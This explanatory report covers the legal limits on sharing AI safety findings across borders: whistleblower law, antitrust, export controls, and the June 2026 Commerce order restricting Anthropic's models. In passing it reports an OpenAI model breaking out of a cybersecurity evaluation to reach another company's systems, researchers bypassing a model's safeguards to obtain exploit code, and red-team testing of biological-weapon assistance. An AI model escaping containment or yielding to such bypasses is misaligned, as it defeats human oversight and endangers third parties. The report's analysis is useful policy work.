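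Former staff have since become bolder. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to the rival company Anthropic, said in a sworn declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025). Current staff still have reason to be careful. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said the executive had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in that position could prove retaliation.

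### Whom a whistleblower may tell

Several laws override these contracts. Whether those laws help the engineer in Dubai depends on what the engineer wants to reveal and to whom.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than a set, very large amount of computing power. It bars them from using rules or contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the developer's transparency duties. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, according to the Labor Code text on FindLaw. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

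The protection is narrow because a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the American legal research institute LawAI, notes that a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes attacks that people direct, however large, though these are among the main dangers that American and Chinese officials want to discuss.

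Only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents can use the catastrophic-risk provision, though any employee may report a violation of the law to a government agency. Contractors and outside testers get no protection. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for one with revenue above $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages. LawAI says the law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent.

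Grassley introduced a broader bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Current federal law does not clearly do this for private-sector workers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection.

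The Grassley bill covers disclosures to "the federal government, including Congress", according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. A wider bill drafted that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* from Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. All of these were still proposals in August 2026.

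The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to Chinese officials, and it may not cover a dangerous test result, which may not involve any violation.

European law allows more. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. They may go public if reporting to the authorities brings no result, or immediately if they have good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain, which a private conversation with one scientist does not do. British law protects warnings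 about danger to anyone's health or safety, and in limited circumstances lets a worker take them to someone other than the employer or a regulator. A tribunal then decides whether this was reasonable, considering who received the information and whether telling them broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else.

Suppose an engineer at a Western AI company knows that a model got out of its test environment, that the company has told nobody, and that the model may reach systems in China. Neither SB 53 nor the federal proposals would protect the engineer for privately warning a Tsinghua professor, and the EU directive probably wouldn't either. A British engineer might have a case but couldn't be sure of winning at a tribunal. A European engineer might be safer posting the warning on the internet, where the professor could also read it.

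An engineer in California could instead report the incident to a federal authority, and the government could then warn Beijing through the incident channel agreed in September. This is a sensible way to handle an emergency, but officials would decide whether the professor hears about the incident. It also doesn't help with the ordinary exchange of test results, which is not whistleblowing.

### Antitrust caution

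Company staff also hold back because competitors are present. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as evidence of one. If engineers from two American companies and a Chinese developer discussed delaying a dangerous model, a customer could argue that they had agreed to limit supply. Sharing a test method carries much less risk, but lawyers often prefer a short approved agenda to deciding exactly what the law allows.

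On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs may well lose, since companies can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But the case concerns executives' public statements, and a lawyer will reasonably worry more about what engineers say in private.

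Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman's position is easier to defend for sharing test methods and incident warnings than for jointly deciding to hold back a product. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the business group opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Even with its approval, private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue, so companies cannot remove the antitrust risk by consenting to disclosure, as they can the risk of breaching a nondisclosure agreement.

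### What a company can lift

These restrictions arguably don't resemble state secrecy. A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who signed it, and breaking it leads to a lawsuit at worst unless a trade secret is involved. An employee can ask beforehand whether a slide is acceptable and get an answer the same day. OpenAI released most of its former staff from the non-disparagement terms within a week of the first Vox report, without any legislation. If no export rule or other law stood in the way, an American company could show Chinese scientists its transcripts after signing a nondisclosure agreement with them.

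The objection is correct that a company can easily lift the limit, but that does not mean it will. A transcript can help a competitor, a bad test result can delay a launch, and an admitted incident can bring lawsuits. Disclosure benefits the public, especially people in China, but the company does not profit from that benefit. OpenAI changed its exit papers only after the press exposed them. The person who decides on the engineer's request usually works in the legal or communications department, and no general rule obliges that person to weigh public safety against the company's interests. Some laws do make companies publish certain safety information, but they do not cover an answer to a Chinese scientist's question.

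Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions because both are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. In principle, that could justify telling a foreign government about a dangerous result even if doing so hurt the business. But the directors decide how to strike the balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, not the company's engineers or the scientists they meet in the talks.

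## When telling a foreign national something counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. Explaining to a Chinese scientist how to make a controlled product counts as an export, so an engineer who has the company's approval to speak in Dubai may still need a government licence.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data about them. A wilful breach of either can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so a company can be fined heavily for an honest mistake.

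### Conversations that count as exports

Section 734.13 of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include giving know-how or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Export lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Section 734.15 covers spoken and written exchanges, so an informal conversation at work can qualify, as can letting a foreign person look at something that reveals the know-how.

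People with US green cards, refugee status or asylum are not "foreign persons" under these rules. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore hear whatever an American colleague may hear, but one on a work visa may not. The ITAR are stricter about people who have changed nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, the ITAR treat disclosure as an export to every country where the listener has ever been a citizen, whereas the EAR consider only the most recent citizenship. A scientist who was born in Shanghai and is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

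The rules also apply to meetings abroad. If the engineer describes American know-how to a Chinese participant in Dubai, this is a re-export to China under section 734.14. Carrying the same know-how to Beijing on a laptop is an export to China. Section 734.18 exempts strongly encrypted files, but not if their owner deliberately stores them in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

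In 2008 a federal jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of ITAR offences. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project, and had taken some of the data on a trip to China. He was sentenced to four years in prison. Military research under contract is very different from an AI safety seminar, but part of his offence was sharing data with students on an American campus.

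Most exports need no licence, and many conversations fall outside the rules. A speaker can find out which rules apply by answering five questions.

### Is the information "technology" or "technical data"?

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. Other information is outside the regulations. Opinions on which AI risks matter most, proposals for an incident hotline and definitions of "loss of control" are therefore not technology. The main result of the imitation-network test, seven successes in twenty attempts, probably isn't either, because nobody could build or run anything with that number alone. The test method is more likely to count as technology, since it could help someone develop testing software. The transcript of a successful attack is more likely still to count if it shows how to write a working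 attack tool.

The ITAR definition, in section 120.33, covers information required to design, produce or operate a "defense article", meaning an item on the US Munitions List. Testing whether a model can help design a missile guidance system would involve such an article if the model gave a detailed answer, but testing whether it can hack an ordinary office network rarely would.

The tester need not know anything secret beforehand, because both definitions apply whether a person or a machine produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests that the Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy group, ran on publicly available models from four leading US developers, working with an expert who had analysed ITAR questions for the State Department. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that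 would probably count as technical data in at least one category of defence article, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the tests show that models can produce text that a lawyer would have to treat as controlled, but not that a weapon built from it would work.

### Is it public, or meant to be?

Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can generally attend. An invitation-only dialogue is not open in this way, so saying something there does not publish it. The exclusion also covers a draft that an American researcher sends to a Chinese co-author or reviewer, provided the researcher intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts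 it.

Section 734.8 also excludes know-how that arises in *fundamental research* and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion covers unpublished results, even when researchers share them in a private conversation. A company that sponsors university research may check a paper for its own confidential information without affecting the exclusion. If it can also block findings it dislikes, the results lose the exclusion until that restriction ends.

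A research result therefore becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep it confidential. A professor who plans to publish a test method can explain it to a scientist from any Chinese institution, but an engineer whose employer treats the same method as confidential may be exporting technology by giving the same explanation.

The ITAR exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR exclusion for published information. It depends on a list of channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and fundamental research at universities. Just Security points out that material on a website may count as published under the EAR but not qualify under the ITAR. A model's answer to one user isn't published under either set of rules, even if the model learned everything from public sources, because the answer went to one person and may combine scattered facts in a way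 nobody has published.

### Is it on a control list, and for which country?

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items and gives each entry a classification number. Each entry has reasons for control, such as national security or chemical and biological weapons, and a chart shows which countries each reason applies to. An American may therefore need a licence to tell a Chinese colleague something they could tell a British colleague without one. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence. However, Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that rules about particular users and uses still apply to it.

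Very little AI safety know-how is on the list. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow. The most ambitious attempt to widen them was a Biden-era rule that would have covered the weights of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A confidential method for detecting whether a model is lying to its users would probably be EAR99, but giving a foreign national access to a whole model raises further licensing questions.

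Sharing cyber tests is riskier because the list includes know-how for developing "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. Sharing a transcript in which the model writes such a tool with a Chinese recipient could well require a licence. BIS has excluded know-how that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to those responsible for the repair. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the company could probably tell the hospital how, but the exclusion would not cover giving the same account to a professor with no role in the repair.

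Biological tests more often involve information on the list, because it names dangerous pathogens and toxins and covers the know-how for producing them. Nuclear information can fall under separate Energy Department regulations. Anyone unsure of a classification can ask BIS under section 734.6, and the State Department rules on whether something falls under the ITAR.

### Who is listening?

Besides its list of items, BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. For many of them, an American needs a licence to share anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 know-how that an unlisted Chinese university could receive without one. Most of the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

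The Entity List has no effect on information outside the EAR. Published papers and fundamental research can therefore still go to a listed organisation.

### Would the speaker be supporting weapons work?

Section 744.6 bars US citizens and permanent residents, anywhere in the world, from knowingly supporting certain military-intelligence users or the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons without a licence. For biological weapons, support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" their design or production. The rule covers the help itself, so it applies even if an American adviser relies only on published papers.

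Research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, almost never raises this problem. Openly published alignment research needs no licence, whatever the listener's nationality. Unpublished know-how may need one, depending on the subject and the recipient, and test material on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons often does. The table gives the usual answers for information an American might share at a safety meeting, assuming nobody involved is working on weapons.

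| What the American shares | With a British scientist | With a scientist at an unlisted Chinese university | With staff of an organisation on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper, or university results intended for publication | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Views on risk, or a headline score | No licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
| A company's confidential method for testing honesty | No licence | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
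| A confidential transcript containing a new intrusion tool | Usually no licence, under an exception | Probably licence needed | Licence needed |
| Confidential know-how for producing a listed pathogen | Usually no licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Technical data on a biological agent modified for military use | State Department approval needed | Approval needed, normally refused | Approval needed, normally refused |

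### The biosecurity tester in San Francisco

The last two rows cause trouble even between allies. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American companies risk breaking export law when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best testers are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries, and sharing controlled information with them can count as an export even if they work in San Francisco.

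In such a test, biologists and specialists in attacking AI systems question a model about each stage of making a weapon. They ask short technical questions, hold long conversations about design, and set multi-step tasks such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and writing the matching laboratory instructions. They also try to get around the safeguards and record what worked. The prompts, answers and final report may each contain controlled information. If a Canadian employee reads an answer about producing ricin, the company may have exported technology to Canada. If an American tester sends a British colleague a method for weaponising anthrax spores, the company may need State Department approval.

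A licence can take a month or more, while competitive pressure pushes companies to finish an evaluation within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company in this position can delay the release, exclude foreign experts and accept a worse test, or break the law and hope not to be caught. A single evaluation may need several approvals, because different people need access to different material and the two agencies have separate procedures. Improving safeguards may require further exports, since the staff who fix a problem need to see it.

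Under the EAR, the difficulty is smaller than this suggests. A company needs no licence to share certain biological know-how with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members, mostly Western allies, coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be enough for a company whose foreign testers mostly come from those countries. For other testers, BIS can approve repeated disclosures to named people for several years, so a company that plans ahead could avoid applying again for each model.

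The ITAR are harder to satisfy than the EAR. They have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so even a British tester needs State Department approval to see it. How often this delays an evaluation depends on how much of the material concerns agents specifically designed or modified for military use. Ordinary questions about a natural pathogen would generally fall under the EAR instead. Companies may still treat the whole test as ITAR material, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will answer.

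The rule on supporting weapons work is also unclear. Read literally, it could cover an American safety tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen, because the description might help a weapons designer. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest testing should not count as support, but they fear that researchers will hold back because BIS has not said so clearly.

They name no evaluation that export rules have delayed, and no company that has paid a penalty over one. The best sign of a practical problem is a letter OpenAI sent to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked BIS and the State Department to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, or to confirm that companies need none. "Vetted personnel"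 could then test without waiting for individual licences. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and the request is one item in a long list that also covers power lines and tax credits. But the company would have had less reason to include safety testing if licences had caused it no difficulty.

Export controls also give companies a reason to test their models. If a public chatbot gave controlled know-how to a foreign user, its maker might be responsible for the export, so the company needs to know what the model can produce. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want clearer guidance, faster licences and narrow exemptions for approved testing organisations that screen staff, keep records and undergo audits. They do not propose removing the controls.

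Neither agency appears to have granted the request publicly. As of 17 August 2026, part 734 of the EAR had no exclusion for AI safety testing. BIS issued another large rule in November, but it mainly concerns chips and overseas data centres. Some companies may have private licences, whose terms BIS does not normally publish. Quick guidance looks unlikely because the Commerce Department is now emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to Powers (2026) in *Mind the Gap*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

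### If the tester is Chinese

Bloomfield and colleagues draw their examples from allied countries, but most of the workarounds are unavailable if the tester in San Francisco is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

China does not belong to the Australia Group, so the company needs a BIS licence before the tester sees confidential know-how for producing a listed pathogen. Officials consider whether the disclosure could make a material contribution to biological weapons. They could approve a trusted employee who has worked in the United States for years, and could let the approval cover several evaluations. They are much less likely to approve a visitor who will return to a government laboratory in Beijing. Either decision would probably take more than a month.

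Under section 126.1 of ITAR, the State Department has a policy of refusing exports to China, so a licence for ITAR material is not a realistic option. The same policy can exclude a tester who gave up Chinese citizenship years ago and holds only a Canadian passport, although under the EAR that person could probably do the same work as any other Canadian. A US green card would remove the problem under both sets of rules.

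The proposed reforms would do little to change this. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that an exemption might cover only people from "specified low-risk jurisdictions", which would almost certainly leave out China. OpenAI's proposal might be broader, because it refers to vetted people without mentioning their countries, but the government would decide who passes the vetting.

A company can give the Chinese tester different work. Tests of whether a model deceives its users, resists correction or follows harmful instructions seldom produce controlled information, and the tester can also use published biology questions. But a model may answer a harmless published question with something more specific than anything in print, so the company would have to check answers before a Chinese colleague reads them, or keep logs and restrict access. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which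 universities and defence contractors already use for this purpose. These plans combine staff screening, logs of how staff use internal models, training and audits.

A joint US–Chinese biosecurity test is possible if its designers choose the material carefully. Evaluators already ask models to engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Scientists from both countries could discuss such a test without exchanging know-how about any listed pathogen, particularly if they intend to publish it. They could not easily compare their models' full answers about the dangerous organisms, which are what governments most want to know about.

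### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a Chinese nonprofit research institute that builds AI models and hosts a large annual conference. It helped convene the scientists' meeting in Beijing that produced the March 2024 statement on red lines. A year later the United States put it on the Entity List.

The listing took effect on 25 March 2025. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BAAI was listed because it had obtained, and tried to obtain, American products to help modernise China's armed forces. It also says that BAAI and another Beijing company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. BAAI's American partners now need a licence to give it any item subject to the EAR, and the government refuses by default. The controls also cover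 some foreign-made items that depend on American technology.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on listings. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. Its members need reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that the organisation threatens American security or foreign policy. They did not publish those facts for BAAI, so outsiders cannot judge how closely it worked with the Chinese military.

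BAAI protested immediately. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes it as "shocked" that the government had listed a private nonprofit scientific institution. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state-owned China Daily, reports that BAAI also argued that its research is publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international AI safety dialogues. Neither point refutes the accusation, since an institute can publish papers and attend safety meetings while also buying American chips for military projects. But the listing does not affect public research, so BAAI's description suggests that much of its exchange with foreign scientists could continue.

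The Entity List restricts exports. It does not forbid contact or freeze assets, as Treasury sanctions can. An American scientist may therefore still:

- attend BAAI's conference and discuss published papers;
- write a paper with its staff and exchange drafts intended for publication;
- explain unpublished results from fundamental research, if no sponsor or employer restricts their publication;
- download its models and datasets, because receiving something is not an export;
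- post corrections to its open-source code on a public website;
- sign a joint statement on the dangers of AI.

Without a licence, the scientist may not hand over a confidential testing tool or explain a company's unpublished training technique, even one that is EAR99. This is most awkward in a closed meeting, where two Americans may give similar answers to a BAAI researcher's question, one drawing on university work that will appear in a journal and the other on company work that will not. The second answer may need a licence. The BAAI researcher could legally hear it without one only if it contained no technology, the company first made it public, or it came under a special allowance for standards.

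Many institutions will avoid BAAI altogether, since declining an invitation is easier than checking each slide. The Wire China expected the listing to make international cooperation on AI risks harder, which seems likely, though nobody appears to have measured the effect. Still, Yoshua Bengio and another Canadian computer scientist, Richard Sutton, took part in BAAI's conference in June 2025, less than three months after the listing.

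The treatment of BAAI's subsidiaries is also uncertain. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would automatically extend a listing to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. In November it suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an American partner can generally deal with a BAAI subsidiary that is not itself listed, as long as the know-how will not reach BAAI. If the rule returns, partners will have to find out who owns each Chinese company they talk to.

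### Work on technical standards

A wider allowance covers people who write technical standards. It was introduced because companies from many countries develop standards together, and some of the Chinese participants are on the Entity List. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, participants were unsure whether technical conversations about unpublished information could break the EAR when a listed organisation was involved. Americans who stayed away to avoid a violation would leave the drafting to others.

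BIS responded in September 2022 by authorising certain disclosures to listed organisations for standards work. In July 2024 it replaced that authorisation with the current provision, section 734.10(b), which places such disclosures outside the EAR. The know-how must be for developing, adopting or applying a standard that is published or that participants intend to publish. It must also be classified as EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or fall into one of a few other categories, such as certain encryption technology.

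The provision was in force on 17 August 2026. BIS amended part 734 again in November, but the rule's summary mentions no change to standards work.

Section 734.10(b) defines a standard broadly, as any document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes "for common and repeated use". Procedures for checking whether a product conforms also count, so a shared protocol for testing whether a model can break into a network could qualify. If it did, American and BAAI scientists drafting the protocol for publication could exchange unpublished EAR99 methods without a licence. The text does not explicitly require them to work through an official standards body, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer one, because a group that meets once and never finishes its document may struggle to prove that it was writing a standard.

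The allowance does not cover know-how for producing listed pathogens, because that know-how is controlled to stop biological weapons. It also does not cover ITAR data or support for weapons work. A joint standard could therefore describe how to run and score a biosecurity test, but its authors would need licences to share the controlled details of the questions and answers with Chinese colleagues.

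### British and European rules

Britain and the EU also control exports of know-how, which their officials call *intangible transfers*, but they have no general equivalent of the deemed export. Under the EU's dual-use regulation of 2021, someone exports controlled technology by sending it electronically to a place outside the EU, making it available online to people there, or describing it to them by telephone. A French tester who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the same Paris office has not exported it, but explaining it on a video call to Shanghai would be an export and would need a licence.

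The EU regulation also covers technical assistance, including face-to-face help to a resident of another country who is temporarily in the EU. Such help may need a licence if it could serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. This rule depends on where the visitor lives and what the help is for, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris would not count as a visitor. The American deemed-export rule depends instead on citizenship or permanent residency.

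British law is similar but stricter on weapons. It controls transfers of know-how by any means, including within Britain, when the person sharing it knows, or the government has warned them, that it may be for weapons of mass destruction abroad. Since 2022 Britain has also applied its controls on military end uses to China. Nationality matters mostly before any conversation takes place, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires Chinese citizens and many other foreigners to get security clearance before they study or research certain sensitive subjects at a British university. Citizens of the United States, EU countries and several other allies are exempt.

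European and British rules also exclude public information, but for unpublished research they exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge rather than to reach a practical goal. The US exclusion depends instead on whether researchers are free to publish and intend to. A university team that tests a commercial model for dangerous biological know-how and plans to publish the results might qualify under the EAR before publication. The same team in London might not, because testing a product is a practical aim.

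Neither Britain nor the EU has an export list that works quite like the US Entity List. A British scientist may share a method with BAAI without asking BIS for permission if the method was developed in Britain and is not export-controlled. BAAI's listing does apply if the scientist passes on unpublished know-how from an American company, even in Britain, because such know-how usually remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

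## When access to an AI model counts as an export

Suppose the engineer in Dubai lets the Tsinghua professor type questions into the company's newest model, but explains nothing. Until June 2026 most American export lawyers would have said this needed no licence unless the model's answers contained controlled know-how. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court decided whether using a model counts as exporting it.

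### Weights, code, answers and access

Whoever has a model's weights has the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a "release" of technology, the kind of disclosure that counts as an export.

The deemed-export rule covers *source code*, the instructions programmers write to train and run the model. It does not cover *object code*, the version a computer executes, which people cannot easily read.

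The model's *answers* can also be controlled, depending on their content, as in the biosecurity tests.

With *remote access*, the model stays on the company's servers. The user sends questions through a chat window or an automated connection (API) and gets back answers, but never receives the weights or the code. BIS has long treated this as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS saw no export if foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary chatbot use meets those conditions. But BIS developed this position for cloud computing,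 before the software on the server could write an attack tool on request.

### The control on model weights

BIS has written one control specifically for the weights of advanced AI models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule it published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

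The control had wide exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. So an American company could probably have moved its weights to a server in London without a licence, but not to one in Beijing.

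Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. In one version of the announcement, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule to repeal parts of it, but withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

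Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, for a ruling. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted its decision to Congress. GAO also found that the control on model weights was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) therefore advised companies to keep checking their exports against it, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might take a different view.

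BIS ended this uncertainty with an interim rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed entry 4E091 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Comments are open until January 2027.

The Commerce Control List now has no entry written for model weights. Unless another entry fits, a closed model's weights would be EAR99, so an American could usually share them with an unlisted Chinese university without a licence. The gap is smaller in practice because developers guard their weights as their most valuable trade secret, and Commerce can stop a particular transfer by writing to the company, as it did with Anthropic in June.

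### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of Amazon's report.

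At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, a notice from the Commerce Department telling a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

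The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

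Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence and standard Commerce had used, whether other models had the same ability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified information in a closed session.

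On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce listed those partners in an annex. Mayer Brown reports that the exemption extended to the partners' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the safer version, which remained unavailable. The same day OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

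Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. By then Anthropic had also trained an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless.

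### The legal case for the order

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

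Neither Section 744.22 nor the 2018 act fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canadians, Germans and people in Beijing. The 2018 act's procedure for identifying emerging technologies includes interagency review and public notice, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it.

It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Technology has to be necessary for some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter named none. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's chatbots existed.

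The hardest question is whether using a model counts as releasing it. According to the Harvard Law Review, it does not. In 2016 BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, design or code.

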